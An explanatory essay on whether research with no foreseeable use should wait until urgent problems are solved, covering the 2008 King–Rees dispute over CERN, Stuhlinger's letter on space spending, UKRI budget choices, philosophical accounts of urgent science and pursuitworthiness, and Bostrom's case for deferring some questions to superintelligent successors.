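# Should Research Deemed Useless Wait Until Urgent Problems Are Solved?

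## The rule that urgent problems come first in research funding

Governments, foundations and companies pay for most scientific research, and they receive more good proposals than they can afford, so they have to choose. One idea is the urgent-first rule, under which research with no foreseeable use gets money only after funders have dealt with the urgent problems. The idea tends to come back when money is short or a crisis is in the news. Its usual targets are fields such as particle physics, space exploration and pure mathematics. People who work in those fields tend to reply that urgent problems never run out, or that research that seems useless often becomes useful later.

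### The dispute of 2008

In September 2008 David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, gave the presidential address at the British Association's science festival in Liverpool. According to BBC News' *'Climate crisis' needs brain gain*, he suggested spending less time and money on space exploration and particle physics, and wanted the most brilliant minds to turn to problems such as climate change. The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, was due to start up that same week. The UK had put more than £500 million into it, the most a British government had then spent on a single scientific project. King said it was "all very well" to find out whether the Higgs boson exists (a particle that might explain why matter has mass), but he wanted to pull people towards challenges "where the outcome for our civilisation is really crucial".

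The standard defence of CERN is that the World Wide Web came out of it. King agreed that Tim Berners-Lee invented the web there, but argued that perhaps he would have done the same in a solar power laboratory, because the invention came from a brilliant individual. John Ellis, a theoretical physicist at CERN, disagreed, saying that thousands of physicists around the world had to share documents and data, and that this need drove the invention. Neither claim can be tested, but Ellis at least offers a mechanism, and it is hard to think of a solar laboratory of the time with the same problem on the same scale.

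The astronomer Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society, replied in a Guardian piece that Physics Today excerpted in *We must not limit the scope of scientific research* (2008). Rees thought it was a mistake to believe that global problems would be solved sooner if researchers stopped trying to understand the universe. He wrote that the two were not "either/or" options and that there was "a positive symbiosis between them". Technology depends on basic research, and even pioneers like Faraday and Rutherford could not foresee how others would use their discoveries.

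King and Rees were closer in their views than this exchange suggests. Both gave evidence to a committee of MPs in 2012, where Rees complained that "in politics the urgent seems to trump the important" (The Register, 2012). He counted energy and the environment among the important things. King's leading example of a pressing problem was therefore, for Rees, something that politicians neglect in favour of more urgent matters, so much of the question depends on what "urgent" and "useless" mean.

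### Stuhlinger's letter

In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun working in Zambia, wrote to Ernst Stuhlinger, associate director for science at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, to ask how he could propose spending billions of dollars on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. In his reply, *Why Explore Space?*, Stuhlinger (1970) wrote that he was sure she did not expect him to give up space research "until mankind has solved that problem", and that he had no intention of doing so.

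Stuhlinger told her a "supposedly true" story about a German count who, some 400 years ago, gave much of his income to the poor of a plague-ridden town. The count also took into his household a man who ground lenses and used them to look at tiny creatures. The townspeople were furious that he was paying for a useless hobby. But the work of that man and others like him led to the microscope, which in Stuhlinger's view did more for medicine than any other invention. By supporting this work, he argued, the count relieved more suffering than he could have by giving the town everything he had to spare.

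The story persuades mostly because the reader knows how it ends. The count told the townspeople he knew something would come of the lenses, but he couldn't have known that. Stuhlinger doesn't mention the counts who backed alchemists without success. The story does show that a seemingly useless project can sometimes do more for an urgent problem than direct relief, which is enough to refute the claim that it never does.

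Stuhlinger also discussed the cost of the space program, which took about 1.6 percent of the US federal budget, or roughly 30 dollars a year from a taxpayer earning 10,000 dollars. He asked, on the nun's behalf, why 5, 3 or 1 of those dollars could not go to hungry children instead. He answered that if Congress turned down a space project, the government would not collect the money unless another department had won approval for an increase that absorbed it. He added that he would gladly pay higher taxes to feed children.

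Most of the letter, though, is about practical benefits, such as satellites that could survey crops and the thousand or so technical innovations that he said passed from the space program into ordinary technology each year. Rees also based much of his case on technology. Both men accepted that research should eventually help people, but they questioned how well anyone can tell in advance which research will.

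### Strict priority and weighted priority

The urgent-first rule has two versions, and arguments against one often don't apply to the other. Under *strict priority*, a non-urgent project can never rank above an urgent one, however promising it is. Under *weighted priority*, urgency adds to a project's score, but other merits can outweigh it. This version weakens the rule by allowing some research without a foreseeable use to get money while urgent problems remain.

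Suppose reviewers mark every proposal from 0 to 10 for promise, and the funder adds 3 marks to the urgent ones. A flood defence project with 4 for promise ends up with 7, which is still below a pure mathematics project with 8. Under strict priority, the funder instead sorts proposals by urgency first and uses promise only to rank them within each group. The flood project then ranks above the mathematics project, and would do so even with a mark of 1 for promise.

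If the bonus for urgency is large enough, weighted priority becomes strict priority in effect. With a bonus of 11 marks instead of 3, for example, no mathematics project can ever catch up with an urgent one. Applicants therefore learn very little from hearing that a funder "takes urgency into account" unless they also know the size of the bonus and the amount of money available.

Few people in these exchanges openly defend strict priority. Stuhlinger mentioned it as an answer he knew his correspondent did not expect. King wanted spending on physics reduced, not ended, so refuting strict priority does not refute his position.

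### Who applies the rule, and when

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, weighs several merits together and has no absolute bar on research that lacks a use. It has £38.6 billion to distribute over four years, now divided into three "buckets". *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?* (Rathbone, 2026) reports that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that about half goes to curiosity-driven research, a quarter to government and societal priorities, and a quarter to helping innovative companies. Within particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics, the science minister's principles for choosing projects include scientific excellence, UK leadership, value for money and the long-term health of research communities (Vallance, 2026).

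An American executive order of August 2025 comes closer to making proposals pass one test before their other merits count. Under the order, grants "must, where applicable, demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities", as Pierce quotes it in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. This is similar in form to the urgent-first rule, but a political priority need not be an urgent problem, and "where applicable" leaves some room for exceptions.

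Private funders and individuals make the same kind of choice less formally. A foundation that pays only for malaria research has put one problem first before it reads any proposals. A company does something similar when it moves engineers from a long-range laboratory to a product that is behind schedule. A doctoral student who leaves cosmology for battery chemistry because climate change is more urgent applies the rule to their own career, roughly as King hoped more people would.

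Funders all have to judge research before its results exist, and this is where Rees's remark about Faraday and Rutherford matters most. "No foreseeable use" describes what a funder can see on the day of the decision, which may be rather different from what the research turns out to be good for. But if nobody can foresee the applications of basic physics, nobody can promise that a particular experiment will have any. The remark therefore doesn't help a funder who wants to address climate change choose between two physics experiments.

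### What a grant costs and what it buys

These arguments rely heavily on three ideas from economics. One is *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the same money or people. If a funder with £1 million can pay for either better flood warnings or a survey of distant galaxies, the opportunity cost of the survey is the value of the better flood warnings. If the money would otherwise have gone back to the treasury, the opportunity cost is the value of whatever the treasury would have done with it, which may be worth more than the flood warnings or much less.

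Stuhlinger's point about Congress concerned opportunity cost, and the particle physicist David Wark made the same point against King. Wark (2008), in *Clouds gather over blue skies research*, put British spending on particle physics, astronomy and space science at £300–400 million a year and called it naive to think that money freed there would necessarily reach the areas King cared about. *Physicists hit back at king after call for scientists to focus* (Rooney, 2008) reports that Wark told the festival about the Superconducting Supercollider, a planned American accelerator. He said that one reason given for cancelling it was that other research deserved the resources more, but that the other physical sciences never benefited. Wark's warning is fair, though he was an interested party and it rests on one case.

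British officials Vallance and Chapman (2026) gave MPs a version of Rees's answer, saying that £1.6 billion for artificial intelligence and £1.0 billion for quantum technology "were not tensioned against", or traded off against, particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. Rathbone had already pointed out that more money for the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds those fields, could mean less elsewhere in UKRI, so somebody was making a choice. Then, in UKRI's *Open letter to research and innovation community July 2026* (2026), Chapman announced that every other research council would defer some activity so that STFC could spend more than UKRI had first budgeted. These deferrals show that fields can compete for money even if they help each other intellectually, as Rees argued.

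Scientists who work in one field are unavailable to others, and King seems to have cared about this more than about the money. He told the magazine Research Fortnight, in remarks reproduced in the blog post *Particle Physics* (2008), that steady funding for CERN had drawn many of the most talented scientists into particle physics and cosmology, "possibly at the expense of other fields". Wark doubted that anyone could push them into those other fields. He said that many of the best young people he had trained were designing financial derivatives in the City of London, and that big questions about the universe drew young people into science in the first place. Closing down particle physics, he argued, would leave fewer scientists overall. Ellis, who was on Wark's side, told the BBC that brilliant people move into other areas of science after studying at CERN. That speaks well of CERN as a training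 ground, but it also suggests that physicists change fields more readily than Wark allowed.

A project's *expected value* is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safe project has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives, and a *long shot*, meaning a project with a low chance of success and a very large payoff, has a 1 percent chance of saving 20,000. If both cost the same and save nobody when they fail, the safe project has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 lives and the long shot 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. The long shot looks better, even though it will almost certainly fail. But it looks worse than the safe project if its chance of success is below 0.45 percent, and few reviewers could tell 1 percent from 0.4 percent in a proposal for something no one has tried. The count's defence of his lens-grinder follows the same reasoning but leaves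 out the probability.

The *marginal grant* is the last one a budget covers, or the next one it would cover if it grew a little. An agency that already funds fifty flood projects and two in number theory has to compare the fifty-first flood project with the third in number theory, rather than the importance of the two fields. If the best flood projects are already funded and the fifty-first would add only a small refinement, the number theory project may be the better choice, even for someone who thinks floods are far more important.

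King and Rees were partly addressing different questions. King wanted *less* money and talent in physics, which is a claim about the margin. Rees's symbiosis argument shows that a country with no basic research would be in trouble, and King could accept that without changing his position. Stuhlinger saw the difference, since the question of 5 or 3 or 1 dollar out of 30 is a marginal one, but he answered it with a point about budget procedure. His letter therefore contains no comparison of the last dollar spent on Mars with the next dollar spent on food.

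Funders make such comparisons when they set real budgets. In 2026 UKRI declined to pay for a full upgrade of LHCb, an experiment at CERN, or for three other projects in the same round. Vallance explained that competitive funding always brings in "many more good ideas than we can afford to fund". The upgrade had to be better than the weakest project that UKRI did support, so showing that particle physics deserves support would not have been enough.

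A decision that barely affects a research funder's total budget can matter greatly to a single field. No minister declared physics useless, but STFC's budget was to stay flat until 2030 while energy, exchange rates and other costs pushed its bills up. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Budget breakdown* put the reduction first planned for physics and astronomy at about 30 percent of those fields' money and 0.6 percent of UKRI's. The final cut, which STFC announced in July, was far smaller, at 2.7 percent of the science budget for these fields over four years. Even so, Banks (2026), in *Future of UK physics threatened by 'ruinous' funding cuts*, reported that several significant international projects had been cancelled, and in November physicists and astronomers were still warning of a "spiral of decline" in universities, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s ‘move fast and break things’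 attitude ‘damaging system’* (2026).

### Three questions that people run together

These disputes are heated largely because people treat several disagreements as one. One disagreement is about timing. Whether some research can wait depends on what people would lose if a result arrived in twenty years instead of five, and on whether the people and skills would still be there. Ken Peach, an Oxford particle physicist, said at the Liverpool festival that stopping investment in his field might do little harm to medicine in the short term but would hold it back "sooner or later". A supporter of the rule could take his point about the short term as a concession.

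Whether the rule ever allows other research to be funded depends on how urgent problems arise. Hunger persisted after Stuhlinger's death, so a space scientist who promised in 1970 to wait until it ended would still be waiting. C. S. Lewis raised the same worry about scholarship in wartime, that the wait might never end. This is a strong objection to strict priority but a much weaker one to a modest bonus for urgency.

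One objection to the rule is that refusing money suppresses ideas. A refusal may only slow the work of a mathematician, who can often carry on with a pencil and a teaching job, but it may stop the work of an astronomer, who can't do much observing without a telescope. It also seems to matter whether the funder refused because the money ran out or because somebody wanted the idea to go away.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone might believe that a galaxy survey can safely wait ten years, that strict priority would in practice make it wait forever, and that turning it down this year isn't suppression.

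## What counts as useless and what counts as urgent

People call research useless for at least four reasons: they see no application for it, they expect its application to come too late to help anyone, they expect the project to fail, or they think the researchers are doing it badly. Someone who wants all of this research to wait until urgent problems are solved has to justify delaying each kind separately, and some of those justifications are much stronger than others.

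### Four complaints about useless research

The search for the Higgs boson is an example of research with no known application. Finding the particle in 2012 taught physicists much about the origin of mass but has had little practical use since. Anyone who wants such work to wait until flood defences are built must believe either that the lack of a visible use today is fair evidence that none will appear, or that a use may well appear but can safely wait. The second belief is hard to justify without knowing roughly what the use would be.

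Other research has an obvious use but comes *too late*. The study Building a New Life in Australia collected data for five years on how humanitarian migrants settled in the country. A minister who must house new arrivals next spring can't wait that long, and more funding wouldn't produce five years of data any sooner. But to dismiss the study, a critic has to show that its results lose most of their value after the deadline. A forecast of next week's storm does lose its value that way, but there will probably still be refugees in five years. Postponing a slow study also means that its results will be late for the next emergency.

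Other research is *unlikely to succeed*. As with the long shot that might save 20,000 lives, a low chance of success doesn't by itself rule out a project. In *Scientific Promise*, the philosopher Enno Fischer (2026) writes an experiment's expected gain in knowledge as Σ p(Oᵢ) · EG(Oᵢ), where p(Oᵢ) is the probability of an outcome and EG(Oᵢ) is the knowledge it would bring. This is an expected value measured in knowledge instead of lives. He distinguishes two things that each probability depends on, whether what the scientists are looking for exists and whether their apparatus would detect it if it did.

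Suppose a particle has a 2 percent chance of existing, and physicists have a detector that would catch it 90 percent of the time. Their chance of finding it is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percent. The chance is the same if the particle is 90 percent likely to exist but the detector would catch it only 2 percent of the time. The team with the poor detector has good reason to wait for a better one. The team with the good detector gains almost nothing by waiting, so if its search is worth the money, it may as well start now.

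The Large Hadron Collider, which David King criticised in 2008, wasn't a long shot in this sense. Fischer describes the search for the Higgs as close to a no-lose situation. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that if the Higgs didn't appear, some other new phenomenon would appear at the energies the machine could reach. They could expect to learn something important either way, though not necessarily anything useful outside physics.

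Finally, some research is useless because it is *badly done*, such as a drug trial with too few patients to detect the drug's effect. A funder should reject that trial even if there are no urgent problems to solve. A flood study based on faulty measurements is also useless, even though floods are an urgent problem. But urgency can affect what counts as good enough. Researchers testing AIDS drugs wanted to exclude patients with other illnesses from trials, because those illnesses make it harder to tell what a drug is doing. Some activists replied that most people with AIDS had other illnesses, and that they needed treatments soon, even if the evidence was less reliable.

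### When a project is urgent

Applicants often call their research urgent when they mean that it concerns an urgent problem. The philosopher Jamie Shaw (2022) thinks this isn't enough and proposes three conditions for *urgent science*. The feasibility condition is that scientists can carry out the project in time, which depends on trained people, equipment, money, the law and sometimes the political climate. The epistemic condition is that they can predictably obtain the knowledge in that time. The moral condition is that somebody needs the knowledge urgently, usually because it would relieve suffering or prevent harm.

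One of his examples is a cost-effective battery for commercial planes, which he thought possible within five years. Large batteries were already fairly advanced, the materials were plentiful, and engineers would need no new basic aeronautics to handle the extra weight. He says the same project would have looked much more speculative twenty years earlier. He uses the battery to illustrate what people can predict, and doesn't claim it is urgent. The project seems to do well on feasibility and the epistemic condition, but the only need he mentions is "some economic demand", which is a weak basis for the moral condition. Someone who thinks emissions from flying must fall within ten years would judge the need differently.

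The forecast may also be too confident. Shaw gives no size or range for the plane, and a battery stores far less energy per kilogram than jet fuel. Five years might be enough for a short flight with a few passengers but far too little for a flight across the Atlantic. So even in a case chosen to show that prediction is possible, the answer depends on how precisely the funder describes the goal.

In an example that Shaw credits to Chris Smeenk, Donald Trump demands a bomb that will harm only foreign spies, and he wants it by next Saturday. Nobody knows how to make such a bomb, and nobody will learn by Saturday, so the project fails the epistemic condition and a funder has no reason to prioritize it. Many people would say that it fails the moral condition as well, so a cure for a deadly new virus by next Saturday is a better test of the epistemic condition alone. Almost everyone would agree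 that people need the cure, but the project would still not count as urgent science.

On Shaw's account, many of the research projects related to a pressing problem may not be urgent. Supporters of the urgent-first rule usually attach urgency to the problem instead, arguing that climate research should come first because climate change is urgent. Under Shaw's conditions, if the world needs clean power by 2050, a design for a fusion reactor that might produce power in 2070 wouldn't get priority for its relevance to energy and climate. It would have to compete with pure mathematics on its other merits. A funder who used these conditions would therefore prioritize fewer projects than the number of pressing problems suggests.

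Shaw's longest example is research on people displaced by climate change. He argues that this research may be urgent for a funder in Germany or the United States but not for one in Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka has a very small science budget and little access to the supercomputers that some migration models require. It is more likely to lose people than to receive them, and it has food shortages and coastal flooding to deal with.

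Even for a rich country, the choice of project depends on a moral question that scientists can't settle. If the countries that caused most of the emissions should take responsibility, governments need models that trace particular weather disasters to human activity, and experts dispute how reliable those models are. If refugees should go wherever they can live best, governments need models of settlement, and much of the data for those already exists. Funders who agree on all the facts about the models could therefore still disagree about which is urgent.

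### How research changes category

Sorting projects by use is also difficult because their uses change as knowledge grows. Shaw calls this the *problem of change*. In the early twentieth century, Max Planck's work on blackbody radiation, the radiation that an ideal absorber of light gives off when heated, was *basic* research, valued for what it taught physicists about nature. It led to the idea that light comes in discrete amounts. By the end of the century, climate scientists were using it for crucial parameters in their models, so it had become *applied* research as well. King wanted to move talent from fundamental physics to climate change, but some of what climate scientists know came from fundamental physics. Research on the Higgs boson may not prove as helpful.

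Practical work can also lead to fundamental research. During the Second World War, technicians had trouble picking out real signals on noisy radar screens. About twenty years later, reflection on that practical problem had produced detection theory, which became influential in psychology. A funder who paid only for research on fundamental questions would have rejected the radar work.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher who thought scientists should choose their own problems, wrote in 1940 that physics had advanced enormously in the previous forty years, but that the discharge lamp then appearing on roads seemed to be the only invention to have come directly from those advances. Planck, Einstein, Rutherford and Bohr had built the theory behind it between 1900 and 1912. Polanyi asked how a body in charge of all the world's science in 1900 could have steered them towards the lamp. It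 would have had to foresee that cars would create a need for better road lighting and that atomic theory would help to meet it.

The planners might well have paid for better gas lamps instead. In a passage that Márta Fehér quotes, Polanyi says that the candle, the gas-burner and the incandescent lamp share only trivial principles, and that each simply displaced the one before. Improving the gas-burner would not have led to the electric lamp. His story is an odd argument for physics, since one street lamp is a small result for forty years of work by people like Einstein. But by 1945 the same physics had produced the atomic bomb, so anyone who had judged its practical importance by the lamp in 1940 would have been badly wrong.

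The best-known essay on this subject, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939), describes a conversation between Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and George Eastman, the founder of Kodak. Eastman planned to leave his fortune to education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him who the most useful worker in science was, and Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible" and that the credit belonged to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electromagnetism in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither was interested in practical uses. According to Flexner, Marconi had only added the last technical detail, a receiving device that engineers had since discarded.

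This is unfair to Marconi, because nobody could send a message with Maxwell's equations alone. Some of Flexner's other examples also fit his argument badly. He says that the mathematicians who discovered probability theory wanted to make gambling rational, and that they failed at that but gave insurance its scientific basis. They had a practical aim, but their work ended up serving a different one. He also praises Louis Pasteur for developing far-reaching theory from the problems of brewers and French vine-growers. Flexner's history is therefore better evidence that uses are hard to foresee than that curiosity is the best way to find them.

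Flexner admitted that freeing scientists from questions of use would also free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money. He didn't justify research by its later usefulness, and said he would rather abolish the word "use". Later defenders have relied more on usefulness. Science Friday's *The Many Uses Of 'Useless' Research*, a 2017 interview with Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the same institute, presents satellite navigation as a practical benefit of relativity. Dijkgraaf says the most useful applications usually come as by-products of basic research driven by curiosity. That may be true, but satellite navigation, like Stuhlinger's microscope, is a case that turned out well.

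Shaw thinks this unpredictability supports neither side of the old argument over whether scientists or the public should set the agenda, because practical work leads to fundamental discoveries just as unexpectedly as fundamental work leads to practical ones. He notices, though, that the standard examples all cover long periods. Polanyi's planners had to predict decades of changes in roads, cars, wiring and the supply of tungsten. Planning an aircraft battery requires a forecast of only five years, during which laws, markets and science will probably stay much the same. Shaw concludes that people can predict the use of research more reliably over short periods, and that the labels "basic" and "applied" are therefore helpful only when research is urgent.

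He offers the general claim about prediction as a conjecture. According to Fischer, Shaw also looked at studies that compare reviewers' scores with later success, and found some ability to predict success within about five years but not beyond. This gives the conjecture some support, although such studies often measure success by citations, and a heavily cited paper may have no practical use.

Supporters of the urgent-first rule have to identify both the projects that should go first and the projects that can safely wait. If the conjecture is right, short-range prediction helps them only with the first group. The uses of projects in the second group, if any, are mostly decades away, and Shaw thinks prediction that far ahead is poor. Supporters can still argue that foreseeable benefits should come before unforeseeable ones, but that is a view about how to act under uncertainty, and it doesn't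 show that the projects in the second group are useless.

### Judging an idea before anyone has worked on it

Philosophers use the word *pursuitworthiness* for how far an idea deserves further work, as distinct from how well the evidence already supports it. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most research favoured the rival theory that acid causes them. Researchers had good reason to investigate the bacterial theory even though doctors had little reason yet to accept it. A result can also be beyond doubt but leave little further work to do. Fischer cites the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who contrasts David Hilbert's work on invariant theory (a branch of algebra), which finished off a research programme, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which started a new field.

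Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher known for attacking the idea of a single scientific method, thought it was a mistake to demand evidence of success in advance. Whether an idea deserves work depends on how it will perform, and researchers can find that out only by working on it. On this view, a funder who backs an idea is acting on hope, but rejecting it for lack of a guarantee is superstition, because only the research could provide one.

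Fischer thinks the dilemma is only apparent, because there can be good reasons to expect research to succeed even when success isn't guaranteed. A new theory may suggest clear experiments, or explain something that its rivals can't. Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, offered a single explanation for the matching coastlines and similar fossils found on different continents. This didn't prove him right, but it was a good reason to investigate further. Such signs mostly help a funder judge what scientists might learn, however. They are much less help in judging whether anyone outside science will benefit, which is what people usually mean by useful research.

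A funder makes an *ex-ante* judgement of pursuitworthiness before the work starts, from what people know at the time. People make a *post-hoc* judgement afterwards, when they know how the work went. Flexner's story about Maxwell and Stuhlinger's about the count and his microscope are both post-hoc judgements, but a funder deciding on proposals has to judge ex ante.

Past results can still help with that, but the answer depends on how far back the funder looks. Particle physicists' record looks superb if the funder starts counting in 1930, but their recent record looks weak because they have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs in 2012. CERN's supporters are now proposing a new collider in a tunnel 91 kilometres around, which would cost at least 30 billion dollars over as many as 70 years. It would reach energies that no earlier collider could, so neither record settles whether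 it would find anything.

Fischer also separates *absolute* judgements, about whether a project is worth its cost at all, from *comparative* ones, about whether it is worth more than another project. He expresses the absolute kind in a simple formula:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

Here PW(R) is the pursuitworthiness of project R, EEG(R) is the expected gain in knowledge, and C(R) is the project's cost. He warns against using the formula to calculate scores, because nobody knows how to express knowledge and money in the same unit. It does help with easy comparisons. If two projects are expected to yield the same knowledge, the funder should choose the cheaper one.

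Under the urgent-first rule, research is "useless" only in comparison with other research, and purely scientific standards are weakest at this kind of ranking. Fischer says that when experiments from widely different fields compete for the same money, there may be no meaningful way to compare what they would add to knowledge. This probably helps supporters of the urgent-first rule, at least in its weighted form. If a panel can't say whether a galaxy survey or a study of river sediment would teach people more, it has to decide on some other ground, and the number of people who will be flooded is a reasonable one.

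### Deadlines inside a field

Shaw contrasts urgent science with what he calls "luxury science", research with no timeline because nobody expects a practical application. One of his examples is testing for Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that black holes should give off. He argues that there is no reasoned way to rank proposals for such research by their chance of success, so choosing between them is a matter of taste. He thinks reviewers can judge those chances better in urgent science.

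Fischer disagrees with the contrast. The name is misleading because it suggests something expensive and useless, like jewellery, although Shaw doesn't mean it that way. Most theoretical physics has no external deadline and costs very little.

Fischer's main objection is that research of this kind has its own deadlines. Shaw allows that scientists in these fields want quick results, but he attributes this to "promotion and prestige", which have nothing to do with the value of the knowledge. Fischer replies that careers affect whether the knowledge is ever produced. If a project will produce nothing for a very long time, ambitious people will avoid it, and once too few researchers are left, the work stops before it yields results. Particle physicists worry that without a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists will have no machine to train on, and the skill of building and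 running one may be lost.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that postponed research simply resumes later, and it seems strongest for work that depends on large machines and experienced teams. But it doesn't make the research urgent in Shaw's sense. The threat to a field is a reason to act soon only if its results are worth having, which is the point in dispute. Researchers in almost any established field could make the same argument, but it can't support an idea that nobody has worked on yet, because there is no community to lose.

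Fischer also thinks that how predictable the success of research is depends more on whether the work responds to a clearly stated need than on time, because with a clear need researchers can define the project, break it into steps and check each one. The aircraft battery fits that account as well as it fits Shaw's. But a clear need isn't always enough. Malaria researchers knew what they wanted for decades before the World Health Organization recommended the first malaria vaccine for wide use in 2021.

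## The case for leaving some research until later

Most people who want to postpone research argue that something else is more urgent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. He argued that some questions can wait because whoever takes them up later will answer them better. The wait he proposed would end when those successors arrive, whereas a funder who waits until no urgent problems remain may wait forever.

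### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with a joke. A colleague of his likes to say that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it. Bostrom calls this harsh but says it "hints at a truth". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length and asks his angrier colleagues to keep reading. The argument goes roughly like this:

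1. The value of a discovery is the value of having the information sooner than people would otherwise have had it.
2. Superintelligent machines, or people with enhanced minds, will answer the eternal questions of science and philosophy better than today's thinkers can.
3. Humanity may never have such competent successors, and making sure that it does is the more pressing task.
4. So some of the best minds should leave the eternal questions until later and work on that task now.

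The least familiar claim is probably that the value of a researcher's discovery depends on how much sooner it arrives than it otherwise would have. Suppose a theorem brings benefits worth 10 units a year once proved, and mathematicians would otherwise prove it in 2035. Proving it in 2030 adds five years of benefits, or 50 units, even if people use the theorem for centuries. If a rival was a month away from the same proof, the winner adds less than 1 unit, however brilliant the work.

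Bostrom accepts that getting a result even slightly sooner can be very valuable when people use it at once. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier in an epidemic may save thousands of lives. Theorists can also build on a new theorem immediately, but he thinks proving it early then matters only if their further work is important and urgent.

Bostrom allows that the fundamental nature of reality may be worth knowing for its own sake. But he argues that even people who care only about such questions should want successors who can make far more progress on them. He calls this "deferred gratification" and proposes postponing some of the eternal questions "for a little while". His argument doesn't require anyone to rank practical problems above pure knowledge, whereas David King had to persuade physicists that climate change mattered more than the Higgs boson.

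He also asks for less than the joke suggests. In a footnote he says he isn't suggesting that nobody should work on pure mathematics or philosophy, and that it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity without thinking about use. He suggests only that "at the margin, some of the best minds" might want to move to other work. This is a much weaker claim than saying all less urgent research should wait, and he doesn't say how many people should move.

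The argument also assumes that people who are good at the eternal questions would be good at the pressing task. Bostrom has some reason to think so, because he considers the control problem (keeping a superintelligent machine under human control) worthy of the best mathematical talent. But a good number theorist might be mediocre at it, or might leave research altogether, as David Wark said many of his young physicists had done. Either way, the mathematics that person would have done would not get done.

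### What readers objected to

Häggström found the argument "wise and balanced", but he noticed an odd consequence of measuring discoveries by the time they save. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a formula for the average minimum cost of pairing up two sets of things, on the same day. He supposed that they worked independently, that a second proof adds nothing, and that without the two groups the proof would have taken ten more years. By this measure, each group's work is worthless because the other would have delivered the proof anyway, even though together they brought it forward by ten years.

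This is a problem for anyone who wants to share out credit afterwards, but less so for a funder, who has to decide before knowing who will succeed. If each group has a 50 percent chance of success and the funder has already paid for one, funding the other makes a difference only if it succeeds and the first fails. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so funding the second group brings the proof forward by 2.5 years on average. Bostrom's measure rightly lowers the value of working on crowded problems, but it doesn't reduce that value to zero.

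The best objection Häggström raised to his own argument was that the value of mathematics might lie more in the work of discovery than in the result, and that ordinary human beings might have to do that work. He rejected it as arbitrary. Very few people can follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and most of them are professional mathematicians, so accepting the objection comes close to asking taxpayers to support mathematics because mathematicians enjoy it. He thought the objection might be stronger for music or chess. He enjoys studying the games of human grandmasters far more than those of computers that play better.

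A commenter objected that mathematicians struggle to understand structures and that theorems are "just a spin-off". Häggström agreed that there is more to mathematics than theorems, but asked why unenhanced humans must be the ones who understand it. If machines produce the results and people only want them to be true, it's hard to see why human understanding should matter. If people want to understand the results, some will still have to study mathematics, though they may learn more from a superintelligent teacher than they would discover alone.

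Another commenter, whom Häggström addresses as Bo, thought Bostrom's view of a discovery was too narrow. Google's original search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result in algebra then about a century old. Bo thought a 50-year delay in proving it would have done no harm, but a 200-year delay would have mattered. Fermat's little theorem, a result about prime numbers, was centuries old when cryptographers began using it to protect messages. Bo asked who could analyse such a process and say which work can wait.

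Häggström replied that researchers have to choose anyway. Nobody gives equal effort to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and to finding out whether some arbitrary interval contains an odd or even number of primes. This shows that researchers can set priorities, but Bostrom's argument requires a harder judgement. A mathematician can see that the Riemann hypothesis is more interesting without knowing when anyone will use a proof of it, but to decide that it can wait, someone has to estimate what would be lost by delaying it. Bo thought such estimates were possible for Ebola treatments and new antibiotics but rarely elsewhere, which fits Jamie Shaw's conjecture that people predict the uses of research better over short periods.

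Philosophy raises a different problem, because some of its eternal questions bear on the urgent task itself. One participant in *Superintelligence 29*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, pointed out that the hardest questions in Bostrom's book are about what "value" means, and proposed slowing science until philosophers catch up. Few people would go that far, but a civilization that wants good successors needs some idea of what would make them good. Bostrom himself says that parts of philosophy bear on these risks. So a funder can't postpone philosophy as a whole, and has to look at what each project is for.

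Another participant in the same discussion used the violinists on the Titanic as a comparison, asking whether they should have stopped playing and tried to save people. The participant thought the answer would be obvious if each violinist could have saved thousands of ships. The comparison works only if violinists are competent rescuers. Someone else remarked that engineers would be more useful than Fields Medallists if time is short. A third participant agreed with Bostrom in general but also wanted more work on neglected diseases, and expected the returns from extra AI safety research to fall fairly quickly.

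### A test for postponing a project

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, offers a simple test for when waiting costs nothing. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. The test assumes that some research technology, perhaps a general-purpose AI, will make a project much quicker or cheaper. In symbols, a funder should postpone the project if

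T + d < U

where T is the date when the technology arrives, d is the time the project takes with its help, and U is the date when people will use the results. Nobody benefits from having the answer before U, so the funder may as well wait and do the work efficiently.

The essay's example is Project Uranus, a study of how best to exploit the natural resources of Uranus, which would take five years with today's methods. Suppose technology that cuts the work to one year will arrive in six years, and spacecraft able to bring anything back are 15 years away. The study should then wait for the technology, because researchers would still finish in seven years, eight years before the spacecraft are ready, and would save four years of work.

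If the spacecraft will be ready in four years instead, a study that waits for the technology will finish three years late. Starting today would also miss the deadline, because the study takes five years by hand, but only by one year. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the results are worth in year 5. A project that fails the test loses something by waiting, but it might still be a poor use of money now.

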